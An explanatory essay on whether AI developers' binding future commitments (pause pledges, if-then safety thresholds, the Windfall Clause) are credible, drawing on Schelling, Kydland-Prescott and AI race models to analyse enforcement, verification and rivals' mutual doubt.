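# Credibility of binding future commitments by AI developers: enforcement, verification and doubt between rivals

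## What makes a promise about the future credible

Companies that develop advanced AI have publicly promised to share very large profits, to stop work if their models become too dangerous, to spend more on safety and to let outsiders check what they do. Most of these promises are voluntary, and many will fall due only years from now, if ever. How far anyone should rely on them depends partly on the company. Economists and game theorists have also long studied when promises can be relied on. They call a promise a *credible commitment* if others have reason to expect the promiser to keep it, because keeping it will be in the promiser's interest when it falls due.

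Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made one such promise in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he thinks it possible to build AI safely, and added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". A competitor such as OpenAI has to decide whether to believe him. OpenAI can be more careful itself if Anthropic really would stop, but would fall behind by doing so if Anthropic carried on.

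A pledge's *trigger* is the event that makes it fall due. Here the trigger is a change of mind among Anthropic's leaders, which nobody outside the company can observe. A *breach* is a failure to do what the firm pledged, whether open or hidden. A hidden breach of this pledge would be easy, because the leaders would only have to keep believing, out of convenience, that safe development is still possible. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei expects that he would notice if safe development had become impossible, and would then stop.

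### Plans that stop being worth carrying out

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of how anyone makes such a statement believable. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house and wants the seller to think that he will go no higher than $16,000. Saying so achieves little. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price now costs him over $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. His claim has become true, and a seller who can see the bet has to take the offer or leave it. (The device has a hole in it, which Schelling points out: the seller can go to the third party and pay a modest sum to have the bet cancelled.)

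The buyer gained by giving up a freedom he would later have wanted to use. Schelling (1980) similarly argues that a person who makes a threat must show that he would have an incentive to carry it out after the event, when doing so no longer achieves anything. The same is true of a promise whenever an agreement leaves someone a reason to cheat.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott later showed that the difficulty arises even when the promiser has perfect foresight and the best of motives. In their 1977 paper, *Rules Rather than Discretion*, a government wants no houses built on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams there. Anyone who believed the announcement would stay away. But people can predict that the government will prefer to protect the houses once they exist, so they build, and the government then pays for the dams. Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*,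 because the plan that was best when the government announced it is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

The two-period version of their model shows exactly where the plan comes apart. The government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well society does. Early decisions depend on the policy that people expect later, so x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂), while x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). The best plan made in advance sets π₂ so that

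$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right]=0$$

A government that decides afresh in the second period sets only the first two terms to zero. The remaining term is the effect of expected policy on early behaviour, and by then the early behaviour has already happened. (The paper's vocabulary is a trap here: a "consistent" policy is the one that gets chosen afresh each period, and it is usually the worse one.)

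For an AI developer, x₁ is what others do because they believe its pledge. A rival might train its next model more slowly, or a legislature might shelve a bill. Once they have acted, the firm already has the benefit of the pledge, and only the burden of keeping it remains. The firm's pledge is, if anything, harder to make credible than the promises of Kydland and Prescott's government, because that government shares the public's goals and the firm has its own.

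### Kinds of pledge

Some developers' pledges concern money, like the Windfall Clause, a pledge made in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI. Others concern stopping or slowing AI development. Pledges to spend more on safety are common and vague. *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control"), a Bulgarian news report of November 2026, says that Anthropic and OpenAI had both pledged since September to invest more in safety, and that both kept releasing their most advanced models. When a spending pledge has no figure or date, a breach is nearly impossible to see. Schelling gives the similar example of a country that agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible".

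The remaining kind is access. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, while Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right". As Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out, Musk's reply contained no specific policy. It endorsed Amodei's position but made no commitment that xAI could breach.

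A firm can bind itself alone, as Anthropic did over evaluators, or jointly with other firms. The other two steps in Amodei's September plan are joint. Companies in democratic countries would first agree on common standards and limits, and then governments, including authoritarian ones, would coordinate.

Either sort can also take an if-then form, which has become the standard way to write a pledge about danger. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the pattern. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay release or further development until it does. In the primer's example, the trigger is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The primer's notes suggest this might mean a chance above 10 percent for a person with a college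 education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A developer whose model reaches that level may release it only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

An if-then commitment with a defined trigger is much better than "we would stop", because outsiders can at least argue about whether the trigger has occurred. Schelling saw that when people cannot observe what they care about, they may have to base the bargain on something they can observe. The substitute is imperfect because nobody can run the true experiment, which would involve novices making real weapons, so evaluators use easier tests and leave a safety margin. The Carnegie Endowment primer concedes that testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability altogether. Some early pledges also left the promised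 response vague. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework said that if safeguards were not ready, the company would pause "or implement additional protocols".

A joint pledge can include a conditional commitment. Sixteen companies jointly announced that they would set danger thresholds and, in the extreme case, would not develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below those thresholds.

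### Sincere promises and credible ones

The credibility of a promise depends on what the promiser will want later and whether others can see that, so even a promise sincerely meant at the time may not be credible. Schelling gives the example of a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner may sincerely promise to stay silent, but both men know that he will gain nothing from silence once he is free. Both may therefore search desperately for a way to bind him to his promise.

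Even a cynical firm makes a credible promise when it signs a contract with ruinous penalties for breaking it. Schelling notes that company law lists the "right" to be sued among the privileges of corporations. This right benefits a firm because nobody would lend to it if they could not take it to court.

Sincerity makes a promise somewhat more credible, since leaders who would hate to break their word have less to gain by breaking it. But competitors cannot measure a leader's sincerity, and the leader's successors may not share it. Much of the argument over whether Amodei is honest therefore does not address what a rival needs to know.

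### The credibility condition

A simple calculation makes this more exact. Suppose the trigger has occurred and the firm must now keep its pledge or break it. Breaking it brings a gain G, for instance the profit from releasing a model that the firm had promised to hold back. Others detect the breach with probability d, and detection then costs the firm L, through fines, lost customers, departing staff or forfeited money. Compared with keeping the pledge, a breach is worth G − d × L on average. Keeping the pledge is at least as good when that figure is zero or less, that is, when

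**d × L ≥ G**

As an invented example, suppose a firm gains G = $10 billion by breaking its promise and loses L = $15 billion if caught. If outsiders have an even chance of noticing the breach (d = 0.5), the expected loss is $7.5 billion, so the firm gains $2.5 billion on average by cheating. If d rises to 0.8, the expected loss is $12 billion, and the firm loses $2 billion on average by cheating. The break-even value of d is G/L, here two-thirds. A penalty 50% larger than the gain is therefore too small to deter cheating when the chance of detection is only even, and if L is smaller than G, even certain detection would not deter it.

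The formula assumes that a firm weighs average outcomes in money and keeps G when caught. If a court can take the gain back, that amount belongs in L. A firm that expects the winner of the AI race to be beyond punishment would estimate L far lower than an outsider might.

When a breach is open, as when Anthropic publicly rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its earlier pledge to pause, d is 1 and the pledge's credibility depends on L. An *escape clause*, wording that lets a firm drop or change its pledge (for instance if a rival does not match it), reduces L because the firm can say that it broke nothing. Schelling's remark about threats, that any loophole the other side can see weakens the commitment, also applies to promises.

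Amodei argues that G is often smaller than sceptics suppose. He says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. If he's right, companies benefit enough from keeping some pledges that no penalty is needed. This seems plausible for publishing safety research or admitting evaluators, but much less so for shelving a model worth tens of billions of dollars. The Carnegie primer, which favours if-then commitments, says that voluntary pledges should not be expected to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities.

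### What distance and uncertainty do

The condition has to hold on the day the pledge falls due, when the costs and benefits are quite different from those on the day of signing. Suppose a firm puts the chance of the trigger at 2 percent and the cost of honouring the pledge at $10 billion. Signing has an expected cost of $200 million, or less if the date is far off, and earns the firm goodwill at once. If the trigger occurs, the firm faces the full $10 billion. A firm with no intention of complying can sign on the same terms, so a signature is a poor *costly signal*, meaning an act that an insincere firm would find too expensive to imitate. The Carnegie Endowment primer counts it as a strength of if-then commitments that people who think the danger remote can accept them, expecting little to follow beyond some testing. This makes signatures easier to gather but also less informative.

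G is also likely to have grown by then. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive proposed to slow, was preparing to sell shares to the public and was boasting of a $30 trillion market. Karpf is criticizing self-regulation in general, but his facts also apply to G, since a leading laboratory could lose far more by stopping than a struggling one would. G tends to be large when a pledge comes due because the usual triggers are themselves signs of success. A model capable enough to trigger a danger pledge is probably the most valuable the firm has ever had, and a profit-sharing pledge comes due only when profits are enormous.

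The penalty for breaking a pledge (L) may not keep up with the gain from breaking it (G). If G grows from $10 billion to $100 billion while the penalty stays fixed at $15 billion, the firm would gain by breaking the pledge even if inspectors were certain to catch it. Inflation would also reduce the penalty's real value. A penalty set as a share of revenue or ownership would at least grow with the firm.

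The people who made a promise may since have left, or may answer to others. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, it had repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. Its new shareholders made no promise to stop. Kydland and Prescott attribute this kind of problem to the lack of any mechanism that makes later decision-makers consider how their choices affect what people expected earlier, even when policymakers are not short-sighted.

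Schelling suggested that parties with little trust in each other divide a large promise into small ones, so that each can test the other at little risk. Some of Anthropic's recent steps look like this. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the November essay, reports a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to improve the next one, and a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Both fall due within months. But they test the firm only where G is modest, and Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for a law that would bind everyone. This may be because waiting puts a firm at a greater disadvantage when its rivals don't have to wait.

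Every way of supporting a pledge changes d, L or G. Embedded evaluators and technical checks on computing power raise d. Reputation, contracts and legal penalties work mainly through L, although a regulator with inspectors also raises d. A company's charter can lower G by changing who profits from a breach, and a joint pledge can lower it by removing the fear that a rival will take whatever the firm gives up. Anthropic said that governments need to enforce the transparency of the safety plans that it and other companies had promised, which would mostly raise d. A pledge like "we would stop" has to be reworded before any of these measures can help, because an evaluator can check a measured capability or a date but not a belief.

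## Why AI firms doubt each other's pledges

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, a questioner asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed, but added that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement." In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why coordination should be hard if both men want it. Each firm may be willing to hold back if it could be sure the other would, but have no way to be sure. Or each may prefer to race even if it knew the other would hold back. These two situations look much the same from outside, but they need different remedies.

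### Doubt and temptation

Suppose two firms have pledged to hold back a dangerous model, and each must decide, without seeing what the other does, whether to keep its word or race. The table gives one firm's payoff on an invented scale where higher is better. In the usual game theory notation, R is the reward for mutual restraint, S is the "sucker's" payoff, T is the temptation payoff, and P is the punishment for a mutual race.

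| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm holds back** | R = 4 | S = 0 |
| **Firm races** | T = 3 or 5 | P = 2 |

Start with T = 3, and let p be the probability, in the firm's own estimate, that its rival will hold back. Holding back is worth 4p on average, because it earns 4 if the rival does the same and nothing otherwise. Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which comes to 2 + p. So the firm holds back if 4p ≥ 2 + p, that is, if

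**p ≥ 2/3**

A firm will race if it is 60 percent sure that its rival will keep its pledge but hold back if it is 70 percent sure, even though its own preferences are the same in both cases. The firm races because it doubts its rival, and good enough information can remove that doubt.

If T = 5, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for every possible value of p. Even a firm that is certain of its rival's restraint races, because 5 is better than 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Each firm has an incentive to race whatever it expects its rival to do, so an inspector who only reassures each firm about the other will not help, and the firm has to face a penalty. The gain from a breach (G in the credibility condition) is 2 − p, so the expected penalty d × L needed to restrain a firm rises with its doubt, from 1 if it fully trusts its rival to 2 if it expects its rival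 to race.

Hassabis says he would hold back if he were sure of the others, which would put DeepMind in the T = 3 version, but a firm with T = 5 would have every reason to give the same answer. In both versions a racing firm earns more when its rival holds back (3 or 5, against 2), so it gains if its rivals come to believe that restraint is safe. Friendly statements about a joint pause are worth having, but a rival can't use them to work out which version it is playing.

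The degree of danger probably matters more. In *Racing to Ruin*, developing the technology further raises the chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. When that risk is low compared with the profit from going further, a firm continues whatever its rival does, but when the risk is high, it prefers to stop if its rival stops and continue otherwise. So as the firms' models become more dangerous, the obstacle to stopping can change from each firm's incentive to continue to its doubt that the other will stop.

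In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can speed up and slow down at will, and work out when they race and when they keep a safe pace. Safety research advances at a fraction g of the fastest possible development speed. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The effective hazard measures how dangerous it is to race ahead of safety. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace together, and both race. If it is above (1 − g)α, a leader would slow down for a while even if its rival never did. Between these two values, racing together and keeping a safe pace together are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

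The paper's numerical example sets g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1, and uses an effective hazard of 0.9. If both firms start level and keep to the safe pace, each is worth 0.4 per unit of current profit, against about 0.345 if both race. A leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then finds the rival still racing, gets 0.340. Slowing first would therefore lose the leader only about 1.5 percent if the rival kept racing, and a joint slowdown would gain it 16 percent, but a firm convinced that its rival will race still races.

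Both papers assume that the firms agree on how dangerous the technology is, but real firms disagree. A company that thinks disaster unlikely may have T = 5, while a rival that thinks it likely has T = 3. The worried company then has good reason to doubt the other's pledge, even if the other is honest.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of a race for advanced AI, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful system. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

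A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is *enmity*, a measure of how bad a rival's victory is for the team. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone can see everyone else's capability, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. If it chooses safety s, the team behind can draw level only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the second team, and losing is worth (1 − e)s. The second team leaves the leader alone as long as s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The winner's safety is therefore

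$$s_{\text{top}}=\frac{\Delta}{e}\quad\text{if }\Delta<e,\qquad s_{\text{top}}=1\quad\text{otherwise.}$$

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.8, the winner's safety is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, so the chance of disaster is 62.5 percent. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, the second team could catch up by cutting its own safety to 0.2. Winning would then be worth 0.2 to the second team and losing only 0.1, so it would cut its safety to just below 0.2. The leader anticipates this and stays at 0.375. Halving enmity to 0.4 doubles the winner's safety to 0.75. Profit sharing, the subject of the next section, works by lowering enmity.

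This model doesn't include promises, but it shows why rivals might doubt a safety pledge. A leader that promised s = 0.5 would lose if it kept its promise, and its rivals could work that out from Δ and e without knowing anything about its character.

### When knowing more makes things worse

In the same model, Armstrong and colleagues found that information can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, e = 0.8 and capabilities spread between 0 and 1.6, the paper's formulas give no risk if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The risk is about 41 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and about 42 percent if all capabilities are public. A team that doesn't know its own capability would take on extra danger for only a small improvement in its odds, while a team that knows a rival is just behind it can see that a small cut in safety will decide the race.

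In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams have no information, but whether private or public information is more dangerous can vary. If capabilities run only from 0 to 0.5, the risk is roughly 69 percent with no information, 81 percent with private information and 79 percent with public information. When each team knows only its own position, the weak teams take the risks. Judging by its title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found a similar pattern.

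Later work makes the finding less general. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that compete to deploy a dangerous military technology. When capabilities are revealed, states may compete less if they learn that they are far apart, or more if they learn that they are close. Races in this model are also usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, finds that a laggard that is not very capable, or is only moderately hostile to the leader, uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

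Knowing the size of the gap between leader and laggard can also make a bargain possible. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact, needing no outside enforcer, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. But when the rewards of supremacy are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large, so the parties need some idea of its size.

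The 2013 result is compatible with checking pledges. That model concerns information about who is ahead, and an outsider could confirm that a firm had paused without publishing how good its models are. The teams also choose their safety level once and can't react to each other, so, as Fudenberg and Koh point out, questions of observing and responding don't arise. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms do watch each other, and a firm can risk stopping because its rival will see this and then want to stop too. Seeing each other clearly helps rivals if they can respond in time. The 2013 result is still a reason to be wary of evaluators publishing rankings of how good firms' models are.

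### Where the doubt comes from

A company's rivals cannot see what it has built but not released. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each AI model is deployed a fixed time after it is completed, and that rivals learn of it only then. A firm that secretly speeds up from g, the rate at which safety advances, to full speed during a lag of length L gains a lead of L(1 − g). If safety advances at half of full speed and models stay hidden for six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed progress. The rival then starts racing too but never closes the gap. If racing carries too little risk, joint pacing fails however short the lag. At moderate risk it survives only if the lag is below a critical length, and at high risk it survives any lag.

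Compliance can be as hard to detect as cheating. If a competitor has released nothing for eight months, it may have stopped, or it may be using its best model in-house to build the next one. *Racing to Ruin* models a random delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. Until then, the firm can't tell whether the rival is still racing. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls behind and the danger keeps growing. If the average delay is long enough, racing forever becomes a stable outcome, even for firms that would both have stopped if they could observe each other perfectly.

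Intentions, like the one behind Amodei's "we would stop", are even harder to see. Fudenberg and Koh model this doubt by supposing that each firm might be a "crazy" type that never stops. If firms think this is likely enough, every equilibrium in their model ends in disaster, even when both firms are willing to stop.

Better monitoring does not always help in this version, because it makes waiting for proof less risky. In one of the paper's examples, a continuing race ends in disaster after one unit of time on average, and each firm gives its rival only about an 8 percent chance of being the kind that would stop. Because disaster is so close, even this little trust can be enough for the two firms to stop together if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units to arrive. If the delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, each firm prefers to keep racing until it has proof that the other has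 stopped, so neither stops. Below about 0.56 units, it becomes worthwhile for a firm to stop first. The exact figures mean little outside the example, but they suggest that a modest improvement in monitoring could leave distrustful firms worse off than either no improvement or a large one.

Firms also misread each other. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay in the newsletter AI Prospects, argues that reasonable hedging by one side can look like aggression to another, and that deliberate ambiguity can look like deception. An escape clause could plausibly be misread in this way. A company may add one to its pledge because it fears being the only firm to keep its word, and a rival may take the clause as a sign that the company plans to break the pledge.

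Rivals also have to guess who will be in charge when a pledge falls due. Suppose a competitor is 80 percent sure that a firm's present leaders would hold back, 80 percent sure that they will still run it then, and expects nothing from their successors. Its p is then 0.64, just short of the two-thirds it needs. New investors could do more damage than new managers, since they may change the firm's payoffs. Anthropic has already sold shares to the public, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was also heading for a public sale, potentially a record-breaking one, but would hold off that year while it continued its safety work. If outside shareholders push T from 3 to 5, a firm that needed only reassurance now needs a penalty, even if the people who signed its pledge have not changed their minds.

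Finally, the winner may be too powerful to punish. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) repeats a concern from the original Windfall Clause proposal that a firm with enormous AI profits may gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it. In the last section's invented example, the firm kept its pledge because cheating carried an expected loss of $12 billion and a gain of only $10 billion. If there is a 30 percent chance that no court can enforce the penalty by then, the expected loss falls to $8.4 billion and cheating becomes profitable. Cooperation in repeated games depends on the threat of retaliation in later rounds, and that threat is also weaker here because the winner may not need to play another round. No evaluator can remove this doubt. It also makes penalties that take effect before the race ends, or money already held by someone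 else, worth more than a larger claim on the eventual winner.

### What people in the industry say

In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It says that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. A copy from late July lists 1,171 signatories, and Fudenberg and Koh cite 1,386 by mid-September. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

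The statement is good evidence that people inside these firms feel the pressure, but it does little to show whether the pressure comes from doubt or incentive. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which is true in both versions of the table (as long as p is below two-thirds in the first). His colleague Shantanu Jain came closer to the incentive version when he wrote that pushing ahead is by default in the interest of individual companies and countries. A company that would rather not slow down can also cite competition as its reason. Signing was easy, since the signatories promised nothing on behalf of their employers.

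The September reporting has the same ambiguity. ABC News listed domestic and global competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, but noted that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. A firm can evidently exercise some restraint alone without losing too much ground to its rivals, but it would lose much more by pausing its best model for a year.

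The same article reports Amodei's argument that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. He had in mind a speed limit agreed between the United States and its adversaries, but the reasoning applies to companies as well. If a firm that holds back alone has slowed only a little, its payoff might be 1 instead of 0. With T = 3 and the other payoffs unchanged, the trust it needs would then fall from two-thirds to one-half. With T = 5, the firm would still race at every level of trust, so a penalty would still be necessary.

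### Whether talk of a race creates one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that describing AI development as a race could do harm. The T = 3 table shows one way that could happen. Speeches about rivals who will never slow down lower p, and once p is below two-thirds, firms that would have held back start to race. Each then sees the other racing and concludes that the speeches were right. Because of the warning, Bova and colleagues wrote mostly of a "competition" for transformative AI, though they found "race" unavoidable when discussing the model by Armstrong and his co-authors.

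One reply is that people who work inside these companies report the pressure, so it would exist whatever anyone called it. That answers the objection only if incentives cause the problem. With T = 5, a firm races at every value of p, so gloomy talk can't change its choice. In the middle range of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where racing and pacing are both stable, expectations determine the outcome, so the objection still applies.

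A better reply is that public talk about competitive pressure can also raise p. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the July statement because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Each firm can now see that senior people at its rivals want the option of slowing down, and knows that its rivals can see the same about its own staff. This should somewhat reassure a firm near the threshold, though less than a pause it could verify. Much depends on how speakers describe their rivals. Saying "We are all under pressure and would like a way out" gives a competitor some reason to hold back, while saying "they will never stop" gives it a reason to race and gives the speaker an excuse to do the same.

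## The Windfall Clause, a pledge about distant and uncertain profits

If every firm racing to build advanced AI promised in advance to share the profits, each would have less to lose by falling behind and could be more careful. The Windfall Clause is the best-developed promise of this kind, although it was designed for a different purpose.

An entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Windfall Clause*, credits the idea to Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the race model. Researchers at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI then turned it into a proposal. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that firms sign the clause before any of them has a serious prospect of earning extremely large profits. A much longer report with the same title (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) adds a legal analysis and replies to objections.

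They worried that AI might leave many people unemployable through no fault of their own, while most of the gains went to the shareholders of a few companies. Money from the clause would support the people who lost out. Negotiations should also be calmer if the terms are settled early, before some parties are very rich and others resentful. The 2020 report is tentative about the clause, and its authors say they are "not very confident that, all things considered, it ought to be adopted".

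### What a signatory would owe

The amount depends on a firm's annual pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. The rates work like income tax brackets, so each applies only to the profit inside its own band. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these figures as an illustration:

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in this band that the firm gives away |
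|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In 2018 Apple's profit was about 0.06 percent of gross world product, so the company would have owed nothing. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only firm in the second band. The researchers found no firm in history that would have reached the third band, where they say a windfall begins.

The main example in *The Windfall Clause* is a firm that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy produces $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The firm owes nothing on its first $268 billion. It owes 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, or just under a tenth of its profit.

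O'Keefe and colleagues list six criteria for a good formula, and several of them bear on whether a firm would pay. Outsiders should be able to tell easily whether a signatory has met its obligations, which raises the chance of detecting a breach. The amount should scale with the world economy, so that ordinary growth doesn't turn a normal profit into a windfall. A firm should always gain by earning more. Under these brackets it keeps at least half of every extra dollar, and the total owed never jumps, so the firm has no reason to keep its profits just below a particular level. Signatories also have to remain competitive, and the formula requires large payments only from a firm that has already beaten nearly all its competitors.

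The payments should also be large enough for the problem. In the example, $488 billion a year shared equally among ten billion people comes to less than $50 each. The total would pay for a great deal of targeted aid, but it would not replace many wages.

The last criterion is that firms should make small payments before they reach windfall profits. A company earning $500 billion in a $100 trillion economy would owe $4 billion. Paying it would build a habit and give a court evidence that the firm meant to be bound. Like Anthropic's short delays, though, these payments test the firm only while little is at stake. Paying 1 percent, roughly what large American firms already give to charity, does not show that a company will pay 20 percent.

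### Cheap to sign, expensive to keep

O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the cost of signing by supposing that a firm in 2019 has a 1 percent chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060, and that it would then owe $488.12 billion every year forever. Discounted at 10 percent a year, those payments would have a present cost of $64.9 billion if the windfall were certain, or $649 million with a 1 percent chance.

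The $64.9 billion figure is too low. Discounting at 10 percent means dividing by 1.1 for each year of waiting, because a dollar invested at 10 percent grows to $1.10. The sum printed in the 2020 report multiplies by 0.9 instead, which shrinks distant payments too fast. The two calculations are

$$\sum_{t=41}^{\infty}488.12\times(1-0.1)^t\approx 64.9\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{t=41}^{\infty}\frac{488.12}{1.1^{\,t}}\approx 107.9$$

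in billions of dollars. The correct present cost is therefore about $108 billion if the first payment falls in 2060, as in the printed sum, or $98 billion if it falls a year later. With the 1 percent chance, the expected cost of signing is roughly $1 billion.

O'Keefe and colleagues compare their figure with the donations of Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, which gave $414 million that year (in 2010 dollars). They conclude that the clause would cost only about 60 percent more, but the corrected figure is about two and a half times Gilead's donation. The comparison is rather unfair to the clause, since it sets all the firm's future payments against one year of Gilead's. The discount rate affects the estimate more than this error does. At 8 percent, the expected cost is $2.8 billion, but any of these sums is small for a company with a real chance of earning $5 trillion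 a year.

The low expected cost also makes the clause legal. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where directors may give to charity if the gift is reasonable and plausibly benefits the company. To judge what is reasonable, courts have looked to the federal limit on tax deductions, which is 10 percent of a company's taxable income. Under the illustrative brackets, a firm would owe more than 10 percent of its profit once it earned above about 1.9 percent of gross world product. But O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts should judge the decision by what was known at signing. They compare it to the stock options Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually brought him over $5.3 billion before tax, which would have been absurd pay for 2005, but nobody could have known that then. Shareholders would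 also have only about three years from signing to sue, so a challenge after the windfall arrived would probably come too late.

Low cost is much less helpful for credibility. The 2020 report calls signing a "convincing, costly signal" of ethical intent but also argues that the expected cost is very low, and these claims are hard to reconcile. The report accepts that a firm should be less willing to sign the more likely it is to earn a windfall. On the corrected figures, the expected cost is about $22 billion for a firm with a 20 percent chance of a windfall and $1.1 billion for a firm with a 1 percent chance. The companies easiest to sign up are therefore those that will probably never owe anything.

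The cost then grows as the windfall approaches. The table continues the same example, using the 10 percent rate and an invented 50 percent chance in 2050:

| Year | Chance of the windfall | Expected present cost of keeping the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1% | $1.1 billion |
| 2050 | 50% | $1.0 trillion |
| 2060 | Certain | $5.4 trillion |

A firm that signs the Windfall Clause benefits long before it would have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that, from the day it signs, it will gain goodwill, recruit researchers more cheaply and face less risk of hostile regulation, and they count this timing as a reason to join. The timing also creates a classic time-inconsistency problem, because a firm that has already received these benefits has less reason to pay when the windfall arrives.

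### How sharing the prize makes a race safer

Bova and colleagues found another use for the clause by adding it to the race model, in which the winner's safety is the leader's margin Δ divided by enmity e. They introduce the pledged share τ, which is the part of the prize that the winner gives away, and donation enmity e_wc. Donation enmity measures how bad it is for a firm when the money goes to the agreed causes, from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

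If there is no disaster, a winner keeps 1 − τ of the prize and values the donated part at τ(1 − e_wc), which adds up to 1 − τe_wc. A loser values the winner's retained profit at (1 − τ)(1 − e) and the donations at τ(1 − e_wc). The donations are worth the same to both firms, so they cancel when one payoff is subtracted from the other, and the gap between winning and losing is e(1 − τ). Dividing by the value of winning gives the effective enmity:

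$$e_{\text{eff}}=\frac{e(1-\tau)}{1-\tau e_{wc}}$$

In the earlier case, with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.8, the winner's safety was 0.375. If both firms pledge half the prize (τ = 0.5) to causes they like fairly well (e_wc = 0.2), effective enmity falls to 0.8 × 0.5/0.9, or about 0.444, and safety rises to 0.3/0.444 = 0.675. The chance of disaster drops from 62.5 to 32.5 percent.

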